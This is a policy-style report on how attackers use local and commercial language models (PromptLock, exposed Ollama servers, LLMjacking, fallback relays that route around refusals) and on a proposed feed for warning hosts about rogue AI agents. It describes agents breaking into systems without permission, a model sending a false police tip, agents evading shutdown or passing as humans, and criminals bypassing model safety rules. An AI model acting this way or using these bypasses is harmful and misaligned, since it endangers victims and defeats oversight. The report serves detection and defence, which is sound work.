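In August 2025 the security firm ESET discovered a program that it took for criminal ransomware and named PromptLock. The program was a research prototype from New York University, whose researchers had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a site that checks files for malware, while testing it. ESET found it without knowing its origin, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If the prototype had used a commercial model, the model's developer could have looked up the account and perhaps traced it to a university.

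The prototype in *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) contains written instructions for a language model instead of finished attack code. The model writes code to examine the computer, picks out valuable files, writes code to encrypt, steal or destroy them, and then composes a ransom note that refers to what it found. After each step, it checks whether its code worked and tries again if not. The model's code differs from one run to the next, so the only hash of much use is that of the program that carries the instructions.

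Raz and colleagues tested the prototype in personal, business and embedded-device settings. They found that open-weight models could write working parts of the ransomware and carry out the whole sequence without human involvement. They tested only open-weight models, partly because cloud providers block such requests and may cancel the API key or suspend the account. This is some evidence that developers' enforcement hinders attackers.

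The study assumes that the attacker is already inside the computer. It does not cover spreading to other machines, getting past security software, or negotiating and collecting a ransom. Real criminals would have to do some of these things, which would create more records for others to find.

PromptLock also needed a connection to a model. The version ESET found used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. ESET explained in The Hacker News (2025) that the program does not download the model, which could be several gigabytes, because the attacker can connect the victim's network to a server running it. OpenAI would see none of this activity, but the victim's network would record unfamiliar traffic. If that traffic led to a rented server, the host could suspend the server, leaving every copy of the malware without a model until the attacker set up another server.

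### Exposed model servers

Ollama, a free program for running language models, normally accepts requests only from the computer it is on. Changing one setting can open it to the whole internet, and it requires no password by default. Some owners probably change the setting to use their model from elsewhere, without realising that strangers can use it too.

The security firm SentinelOne worked with Censys, a company that scans the internet, to find these servers. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 servers in 130 countries over 293 days. China had just over 30% of the servers, according to The Hacker News (2026), which covered the study in January. About 36% of the servers appeared only once, while the 13% that appeared more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of the observations. SentinelOne estimates that about 23,000 servers form the persistent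 core.

The scan counted the servers that strangers could use but did not measure how many of them criminals had used. The total may also be too high if the scan counted a home computer again each time its address changed. SentinelOne does not explain how it handled this.

Over 48% of the servers reported support for tool calling, which lets a model operate other software. SentinelOne considers this the most serious risk because a stranger might be able to use the model to reach the owner's private files. But a server can report support for tool calling even if its owner has not connected any tools. At least 201 servers had standard instructions for the model to ignore safety rules.

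Large cloud companies hosted 32% of the servers, and another 32% were on home and telecom networks. A cloud company can switch off a customer's server or tell the customer to add a password. This is fairly easy for the host, because the customer is paying for a stranger's computing and would probably be glad to know. An internet provider can warn a household, but SentinelOne notes that security teams often have no authority over a computer in someone's home.

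SentinelOne could not classify the network type of 16 to 19% of the servers, depending on the method, and describes nearly a fifth as anonymous. That description may overstate the problem, because the company responsible for a network may still be easy to find when a database doesn't list the network's type. SentinelOne does not mention warning any owners or hosting providers.

*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a June 2026 case in which someone used an exposed Ollama server to run an automated hacking tool. Sysdig, the security firm where Clark works, could see the requests reaching the server and captured the instructions the tool sent with them. The tool had the model identify a target's software, match it to known flaws, write code to exploit them and search stolen files for passwords. The tool ran the password search well over a hundred times.

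Sysdig recorded four sessions from four Indian IP addresses, one on June 12 and three on June 14, totaling about 15 hours. The user added stages to the tool and rewrote others during the sessions, so Sysdig was probably watching its development. Every target was on a private network, and some were practice applications that the user had apparently made up. Clark acknowledges that the tool might have a legitimate purpose, though using someone else's server without permission is still illegal.

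The tool requested at least seven models by name from the server, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that Ollama cannot run. The user had apparently designed it to work with paid services and then connected it to a free one. The three companies might have noticed the earlier work if the user had tried the tool on their platforms, but they could not see these sessions.

Sysdig's view was unusual because the owner of an exposed server would normally notice, at most, that it was busy. Clark published the four addresses but warns that they may not last. He considers the distinctive text markers in the tool's commands a better sign of the tool, and a company could search its logs for them whichever model the attacker used. Clark does not mention contacting the internet providers behind the addresses.

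A month earlier, Sysdig had seen an AI-run attack from the target's side. According to The Hacker News (2026), an attacker broke into a server through a recently disclosed flaw in Marimo, a program for writing and running code. An AI agent then took two cloud credentials from the server and used them to get a login key from Amazon's service for storing secrets. With that key, it opened eight short sessions on another server and copied a whole database in under two minutes.

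Sysdig could not see the agent's model or prompts this time, but could reconstruct the attack from the stolen credentials, the logins and the addresses they came from. Amazon may also have had records of the requests for the key. An investigator could recommend replacing the credentials and fixing Marimo without knowing which model the attacker had used.

### One attack, run two ways

Suppose a fraudster plans to steal email passwords from an accountancy firm, copy its clients' files and demand cryptocurrency for not publishing them. The fraudster has registered a domain that resembles the firm's and rented a small server to host a fake login page.

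In the first version, the fraudster uses a commercial AI service. On Monday they paste in the code for the login page, which includes the domain, and ask why it does not save passwords. A classifier flags the conversation. On Tuesday an investigator bans the account and warns the firm, the registrar and the host. If the host acts quickly, the page is offline before the fraudster sends the emails on Wednesday.

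In the second version, the fraudster does the same work with a model running on their own computer. The host has a new customer with a small website and the registrar has sold another domain, so neither has much reason to look closer. On Thursday an employee reports a strange email, and the firm's security company sends the host the same domain and server address that the AI developer would have sent on Tuesday. The host can still suspend the server, but the fraudster may already have the files.

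| Detail | If the model runs on a developer's platform | If it runs on the attacker's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | The developer may have them | Only the attacker has them, unless the malware contains them |
| AI account and login addresses | The developer | Do not exist |
| Payment for the model | The developer and a payment company | Does not exist |
| Domain | The registrar and anyone who received the emails | The same |
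| Server address and payment to the host | The host | The same |
| Malware, if the attacker uses any | Victims and security firms | The same |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | The victim and anyone who reads the public record of transactions | The same |

In the second version, the accountancy firm gets no early warning and no explanation of what the page is for. In a real case, the Iranian state hackers known as TEMP.Zagros asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the domain of their command server and its encryption key, and Google Threat Intelligence Group used this information to disrupt the wider campaign. If the hackers had used a local model, Google would have had to learn those details some other way.

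Prompts can also be stored outside the developer's records. The malware programs LameHug and PromptLock both contained their prompts, so anyone who analysed the files could read them. A security firm could then search for the same text in other files. If the fraudster ran the model on a rented server, the host would have a second payment to examine, probably larger than the one for the website.

### Actors who use several models

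Attackers can use both a developer's platform and a model of their own. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes cases in which attackers typically planned with ChatGPT and used other models to carry out the plan. A developer may therefore see the planning without knowing whether the plan was carried out.

One group of Chinese-language ChatGPT users wrote phishing emails and worked on malware. They also researched how to build a system that would use DeepSeek to find targets on the web and write a message likely to interest each one. OpenAI could not tell whether they built it or, if they did, which model it used. OpenAI could warn others about the plan, but it had no phishing emails from any finished version to share.

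In February 2026, OpenAI described a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had given ChatGPT status reports about influence operations. According to CyberScoop, the reports mentioned models such as DeepSeek running on local machines. If the user had also written the reports with one of those models, OpenAI would probably not have known about the operations.

Anthropic has found several people who used Claude to build or improve systems that could keep running without it. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform uses local models on the customer's premises, so banning the consultant stopped the design work but not the surveillance, and no outside host could switch the platform off. A Chinese weapons researcher wrote software for planning attacks on air defences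 with Claude's help and connected it to a model on an internal network.

Some users switch models when one refuses a request. In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that gave virologists and other researchers access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform's developer had added a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic told the affected AI companies and government authorities. It also worked with unnamed partners, which may have included hosting providers, to take down the relay networks that disguised where the requests came from. The operator regained access to Claude within days.

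In these cases, the AI companies could tell one another what to look for as long as each part of the work ran on a company's platform. If the dating app studio had used local models to suggest replies and edit pictures, instead of other companies' services, Anthropic would have had nobody to notify about that work.

### How much the missing records matter

One view is that open weights make developers' monitoring largely irrelevant. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so an attack that first requires a closed model may work with a downloaded one months later. Many attackers do not need the best model. OpenAI wrote in its 2026 cybersecurity action plan that capable mid-tier systems can already give attackers a meaningful advantage. The model PromptLock uses has about 20 billion parameters and can run on one well-equipped computer.

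Distillation may also help open-weight models catch up. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even if the copied conversations contain little about those subjects. Anthropic did not publish the details in its September report, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

The other view is that attackers still leave plenty of evidence with other companies. The most capable open-weight models need several expensive chips, which most criminals would have to rent from a hosting provider. The exposed servers that SentinelOne studied are a poor substitute. The most common models on them had 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the model formats were heavily compressed to fit on ordinary hardware. Such models can write scam messages, but carrying out a long intrusion is much harder for them.

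Services that appear independent of the large developers may still rely on their models. Google reported in 2026 that Xanthorox, which criminals advertise as its own model, ran on commercial models with their safety rules bypassed. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 requests for its Kimi models to Claude in ten days. One user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought Kimi was analysing surveillance footage of a person, but the requests were going to Claude. Anthropic could see this only because the user relied on Moonshot's online service. If the user had downloaded Kimi's weights, the footage could have stayed on their own computer.

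The Malian consultant and the Chinese weapons researcher had local models and used Claude as well, which suggests that Claude was better at some of the work. These cases don't show that serious attackers in general still prefer closed models, because developers can report only on people who use their platforms. A study of banned Claude accounts will never include an attacker who does everything locally, however common such attackers become.

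How much visibility developers lose probably depends most on the type of misuse. A small model is often good enough for scam messages and propaganda, so a developer can easily lose sight of the whole operation, though telecom and social media companies can still see the messages and the accounts that send them. Closed models still have an advantage in long attacks that an AI agent runs largely by itself, so developers will catch some attackers who would rather have used a local model. That advantage shrinks each time a more capable open-weight model comes out.

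If a developer sees a new kind of attack on its platform and publishes the method, defenders still have months to prepare before an open-weight model catches up and attackers can do the same thing locally. GTG-20006's habit of rebuilding malware until security products missed it is a good example of a method to publish. If another group copied it, better detection of the malware's behaviour might help, but a list of GTG-20006's old servers would not.

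Once attackers move to models they run themselves, the first warning has to come from a victim, a security firm, an inference provider or a host. A host that suspends a rented server running a model may have the only copy of the prompts besides the attacker's. If the law and its contract with the customer allow it, the host could share the relevant prompts with a security firm or the model's developer. The security firm could look for the same methods elsewhere, and the developer could test whether its next model would refuse the prompts.

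## What a feed about autonomous agents would need

As of early December 2026, no established feed warns hosting providers about AI agents that act without human direction. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers "model autonomy", but only its six members receive the information. The nearest proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a draft that members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published on August 4, 2026. Nvidia had launched the alliance about a week earlier with Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other technology companies.

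The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a draft under which companies would confidentially report incidents and near misses so that others could learn from recurring failures. Hosting providers could take part, since THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) lists "evaluation, hosting, cloud, and tool providers" among the proposed members. SAFE was still a proposal in September.

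Members would have to report an AI system that got into somebody else's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and SAFE within four business days. They would follow with a preliminary public report within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90.

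These deadlines are better suited to learning from an incident than to stopping one. OpenAI's agents were in Hugging Face's production systems for about three days, so a report on the fourth business day would have come too late to help remove them. The duty to notify affected organisations applies sooner, but a host that has unknowingly rented a server to an agent may not count as affected. SAFE might also publish machine-readable detection rules, which would be closer to a feed, but these describe types of behaviour, and a host needs to know which server to check.

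Other projects collect information about agents for different purposes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has 487 records of past incidents, most sorted by what went wrong. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, looks for scheming in chatbot conversations that users shared publicly. It found 698 credible incidents in more than 183,000 transcripts, but a transcript can rarely be traced to a server.

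ThreatNet, a small site, calls itself a live threat feed. Its *clawdhub1 Is Active. Nobody Shared the Alert* (February 2026) listed 15 active threats and 341 compromised add-ons, agents and accounts in one group of agent tools. It is unclear who runs the site or whether anyone acts on its alerts.

### Agents that identify themselves

A feed would be less necessary if every agent carried a label showing who was responsible for it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes such labels, with a separate ID for each running instance of an AI system, such as one chat session. Anyone dealing with an instance could use its ID to look up information such as its safety certifications or whom to contact to shut it down.

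*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) describes shared systems that could be built around agents. Some would tie an agent's actions to a person or company. Others would keep agent traffic in separate channels, collect reports of incidents, or undo what an agent had done. With such systems, a bank might refuse payments from an agent that isn't tied to a responsible person, or reverse a payment that an agent should not have made.

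Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare helped to develop and the Internet Engineering Task Force has been working to standardise, already does a small part of this. It lets a website check who runs an automated visitor:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other on its own website.
2. The agent's software uses the secret key to sign each web request. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and expires after a set time, so a thief who copies it can't use it elsewhere or much later.
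3. The site, or a company that handles its traffic, fetches the published key and checks that it matches the signature.

OpenAI began signing requests from its ChatGPT agent in 2025, Cloudflare checks signatures for the websites it serves, and Amazon added signing to a browser it offers for agents. If Anthropic had signed the requests of the Claude model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the website had kept the signatures, the police could have seen where the tip came from without waiting for Anthropic to tell them.

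A valid signature shows that whoever holds the secret key sent the request, not that the agent is behaving well. An agent trying to avoid shutdown would have no reason to sign, because the signature can be traced to the people who can shut it down. Leaving it out attracts little attention, since ordinary browsers don't sign their requests either. An agent could also steal another operator's key and sign with that.

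An agent may also send unsigned requests without trying to hide. The browser or other tool that the operator provides usually signs the requests, so an agent that writes its own short program to fetch a page may bypass the signing. Web Bot Auth covers only web requests, and an agent may log in to a database or remote server without making any.

Websites could turn away automated visitors that don't sign, but agents can pass as people. They can use ordinary browsers, work at a human pace and pass tests meant to keep bots out, according to *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control. Signatures would therefore help a feed mainly by clearing honest agents of suspicion, which would leave investigators fewer servers to check.

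### One entry, field by field

If a security firm sees a rented server attacking a website where programmers store code, it could send the following entry. The entry is invented and uses an address reserved for examples.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the sender observed | Between 02:10 and 09:45 UTC on March 3, the server tried 340 leaked access tokens on the site, and two worked |
| Evidence that an agent is acting | A public file posted from the server contains a plan and messages addressed to other agents |
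| Server, credential or account | 198.51.100.23; fingerprints of the two working tokens; name of the account that posted the file |
| Confidence | 95% that the server attacked the site; 60% that an agent was acting without human direction |
| Expiry date | March 6 for the address; for the tokens, whenever the site cancels them |
| Action requested | Host: block outgoing connections, keep the disk and contact the customer. Code site: cancel the tokens |

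The second field is the hardest to fill in. In November 2026, CISA warned that attack tools built on AI agents let attackers work faster and reach more targets but do not change the attackers' methods or the flaws they exploit (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). The methods alone therefore give little indication of whether an agent or a person is in charge.

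Timing is also weak evidence that an agent is at work. In interviews, experts told Bollinger and colleagues about an agent that was active on a code site for 56 hours without a break, which no person could manage. But a simple scheduled program can also run that long, and an agent can take breaks if its operator tells it to. The study rates this kind of sign as low value.

One interviewee, a software engineer, thought it "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people, and advised treating agents like human attackers. This makes sense for a host's first step, because the host needs to stop a server that is attacking a website, whoever controls it. The difference matters more afterwards, because an agent may have an AI developer that can shut it down everywhere at once, and may have copied its tools to other servers. The sender should be free to write "unknown" in this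 field, so that uncertainty about the agent does not delay a warning about the server.

Hosts and AI developers could fill in this field together. The study's interviewees had most confidence in watching for traffic to the companies that run large models, because an agent that uses one of these models has to contact the company's servers for every step of its reasoning. Many ordinary business servers do the same, so the traffic alone is not suspicious. But if a host told Anthropic that a server under investigation was calling Claude, Anthropic could look up the address and time in its logs, find the API key, and perhaps read the prompts. The prompts might show that a person was giving orders, or that the agent had received no messages from anyone for a week. If the agent ran an open-weight model on the rented server, there might be no such traffic.

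Payments are another lead. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent would use about $75 worth of model output a day, so somebody's account is probably being charged, although the account holder may be a victim of theft.

The third field should hold a hash of a stolen key or token, never the working string. The company that issued the key or token can hash its own and look for a match, as OpenAI and Hugging Face might have done with the credentials that linked their investigations in July 2026. Sharing a hash is safe for long random strings. A short password is easy to guess from its hash, so the sender should give it only to the company whose system it opens.

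The entry gives 95% confidence that the server was attacking someone and 60% confidence that a rogue agent had taken it over, because either figure alone could mislead. A host that saw only "60%" might ignore a server that was almost certainly attacking someone, and a host that saw only "95%" might tell a customer it was sure a rogue agent had taken over their machine.

The expiry dates differ because hosts reassign addresses, while a stolen token stays dangerous until its issuer cancels it. STIX, the common format for exchanging indicators, already has fields for a confidence score, an end date and whether an entry has been withdrawn. A feed about agents could probably use STIX with a few additions, such as a field for evidence that an agent is acting.

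### Twenty agents among a million servers

The confidence figures matter most if hosts suspend servers automatically. The following numbers are invented, but they show why automatic suspension is risky when a host is looking for something very rare.

Suppose hosting companies rent out a million servers, and 20 of them run ownerless agents, which nobody directs or admits to running. A behavioural detector, which looks for suspicious patterns of activity, catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other servers. Matching servers against a list of exact details from earlier cases, such as addresses and fingerprints of stolen tokens, catches only 30% of the agents but wrongly flags just one server in a million.

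| | Behavioural detector | Exact-match list |
|---|---|---|
| Agents found | 18 | 6 |
| Agents missed | 2 | 14 |
| Other servers flagged | About 1,000 | 1 |
| Chance that a flagged server runs an ownerless agent | 1.8% | 86% |

The detector correctly clears 99.9% of the innocent servers, but there are so many that the 0.1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the agents. If hosts automatically suspended every server it flagged, they would cut off more than 50 innocent customers for each agent. To match the list's six agents found for each false alarm, the detector could wrongly flag only about three servers in a million.

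A host might still accept the false alarms if the agents were dangerous enough. Suppose each wrongful suspension costs the customer $2,000. Suspending all the flagged servers would cost about $2 million, or $111,000 for each agent stopped, compared with about $330 using the list. An agent breaking into a hospital could easily do more than $111,000 of damage, although the 1,000 innocent servers might also include a hospital's. The host and its customers would bear the cost while most of the benefit went to strangers, so few hosts would choose to suspend every flagged server on their own.

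Having people check the alerts first would avoid most of the harm. But at 15 minutes each, 1,018 alerts would take one person more than six working weeks, and many of the agents could have moved by then. A second automatic check could shorten the queue. If it caught 90% of the agents that reached it and wrongly flagged 1% of the other servers, about 16 agents and 10 innocent customers would remain, which a person could review in a day. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a security researcher's server might well set off both.

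The result also depends on how common ownerless agents are. With 2,000 among the million servers, the same detector would find 1,800 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 other servers, so nearly two in three alerts would be correct. Nobody knows the real number, so a host can't tell how far to trust such a detector until people have checked a good sample of its alerts.

Experience in computer security also favours lists. A security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that years of trying to flag unusual behaviour automatically had "never really succeeded", and that signatures written by people worked better. But a list covers only behaviour that somebody has already seen. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that failures by agents often leave "no signature to match" (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). An agent that writes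 new code for every server would leave few file hashes worth sharing.

Stolen credentials may be a better choice for the list. An agent can rewrite its own tools, but a stolen token works only if the agent uses the exact string its issuer created. A list of tokens and accounts could therefore stay useful even if no two agents ran the same software.

An exact match should be enough for a host to act automatically if the entry is recent and has a high confidence score, but the action should be easy to reverse. Blocking a server's outgoing connections for a few hours would stop most attacks without deleting anything, although it could still take a customer's business offline. A behavioural alert should only prompt the host to investigate, for example by checking whether the server has contacted any address on the list.

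Even the list's low error rate could be misleading, because one wrong entry can affect every company that acts on the feed, while a mistake in one host's detector affects only that host's customers.

### Who sends, receives and checks the entries

Victims and security firms would probably send most of the entries, since they see the attacks. AI developers could add evidence from their logs, and hosts could list other servers that the same customer rents. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information often doesn't reach the people who need it because nobody has the job of receiving it, so each member of a feed would need a named contact who could act on an entry at night or over a weekend.

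The feed's operator could look up who holds each address and send each host only the entries about its own servers. This would spare small hosts the many irrelevant indicators that participants in CISA's feed complained about. It would also make it harder for an attacker to join as a host and learn which of the attacker's servers others had found.

The feed's operator could check who a sender is but would rarely have time to check what the sender saw. It could wait to mark an entry as suitable for automatic action until a second company supplied its own evidence. That company would have to say what it observed itself, because otherwise firms that copied the same mistaken entry would seem to confirm it independently. Waiting for confirmation would delay some good warnings, so the hosting provider should receive the entry at once and decide whether to review it by hand.

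Some senders might lie. A business could falsely report a competitor's server, and an agent with a stolen login could fill the feed with false entries to hide the true ones. The feed's operator should record how often each sender's entries turn out to be wrong and stop passing on entries from senders who are careless or dishonest. To do this, the operator needs hosts to report what they found, which they seldom do now.

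Under the draft of SAFE, no single company would control its findings, and government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers", according to Axios. This is a sensible arrangement. A government-run feed might get reports more easily from companies under investigation, but foreign hosts could be reluctant to join.

A victim or host also needs a way to ask AI developers whether an agent is theirs. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. Its advice includes setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. When Hugging Face discovered its intruder, it could have used such channels to send the same few indicators to every large developer. OpenAI might then have recognised the name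 of its own server several days earlier.

The agencies define a "control incident" as one where an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's rules or security measures. This excludes cases where an agent follows an attacker's hidden instructions. A developer with the agent's full records can apply this definition, but a host can't, because it doesn't know what instructions the agent received. A feed would have to accept entries about both kinds of incident and leave the developer to classify them later.

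### When the wrong customer loses a server

In the calculation, the exact-match list wrongly flags one customer. That customer might be a small shop that has just rented an address an agent used last week. The host should immediately tell the shop why it was suspended, when the alleged attack happened and how to reach a person. The host may have to withhold the sender's name, but without the time of the alleged attack, the shop could not point out that it rented the server only the day before the suspension.

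The host should restore the server if the sender can't support the entry within a short period, such as 24 hours. Otherwise the shop would have to prove that no agent had ever run on its machine, which is almost impossible. The host should also send the correction back to the feed so that the operator can withdraw the entry everywhere. If the shop had to appeal to every company that received the entry, it might never find them all.

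An agent could also write a persuasive appeal, so the host can't base its decision on a well-written email. The host could call the phone number on the account or ask for a recent invoice. If a thief or an agent opened the account with stolen details, the person who answers might say they never rented a server, which would settle the matter. A customer who doesn't answer may just be on holiday, so the host should keep the disk for several weeks before deleting anything.

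The law offers only partial help. The EU's Digital Services Act generally requires a host that suspends a customer over illegal content or a breach of its terms to give reasons and to mention any automated decision. But the Act requires only online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, to have an internal complaints system, and a company that just rents out servers is usually not one. The feed's operator could make an appeals process a condition of joining. It could also set up a small fund to compensate customers. Members would pay for the fund, which would give them a reason to keep bad entries out.

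### Reporting one's own agent

An AI developer is often the only company that knows its agent has attacked someone, and it has several reasons to keep quiet. It could be sued, competitors in the feed could learn what an unreleased model can do, and journalists could find out about the attack before the developer has worked out what happened. The Frontier Model Forum says that sharing quickly loses its value when companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage.

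SAFE would ask developers to report anyway. Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so a developer whose agent believed it was in a simulation would still have to report the break-in. This rule is good for the victim, because stolen passwords are just as dangerous either way. But Axios notes that SAFE offers no formal legal protection to companies that disclose damaging details.

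Nvidia's Julien Soriano said there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. However, the companies with the most to disclose had not joined the alliance. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a member. One expert interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues considered voluntary sharing of safety data "deeply unlikely" and saw regulation as the only realistic way to get it.

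That prediction looks a little too pessimistic after the summer of 2026, when both companies published accounts of break-ins by their own agents. Anthropic published its account even though the victims it reached hadn't noticed the break-ins. But both accounts came after Hugging Face had disclosed its intrusion, so it is hard to know whether either company would have come forward if no victim had done so first.

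SAFE's designers modelled it on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and others. Pilots have a strong incentive to report, because the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. SAFE also takes confidential reports, but it has no regulator that could waive penalties in return.

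A similar waiver for AI developers would probably bring in more reports of near misses, such as an agent that tried a stolen password and failed. Krell considers these the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes them now. But the aviation waiver does not cover accidents or crimes, and a break-in like the one at Hugging Face looks more like an accident than a near miss. Extending the waiver to break-ins would be hard to justify to the victims, especially if it also limited their right to sue.

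For those cases, a legal duty to warn would work better than a reward for honesty. The law could require a developer to give the victim and any host involved the relevant addresses, times and credentials within a day of discovering a break-in, and allow several weeks for the explanation. The developer would not need to describe the model in the first message or explain why the agent broke in, which it may not know yet. It could send the message through the feed's operator, who would know the developer's identity and could pass on the host's questions. A developer could still avoid the duty by not looking closely at what its agents did, so the law would also have to require developers to keep records of their agents' actions and search them regularly.
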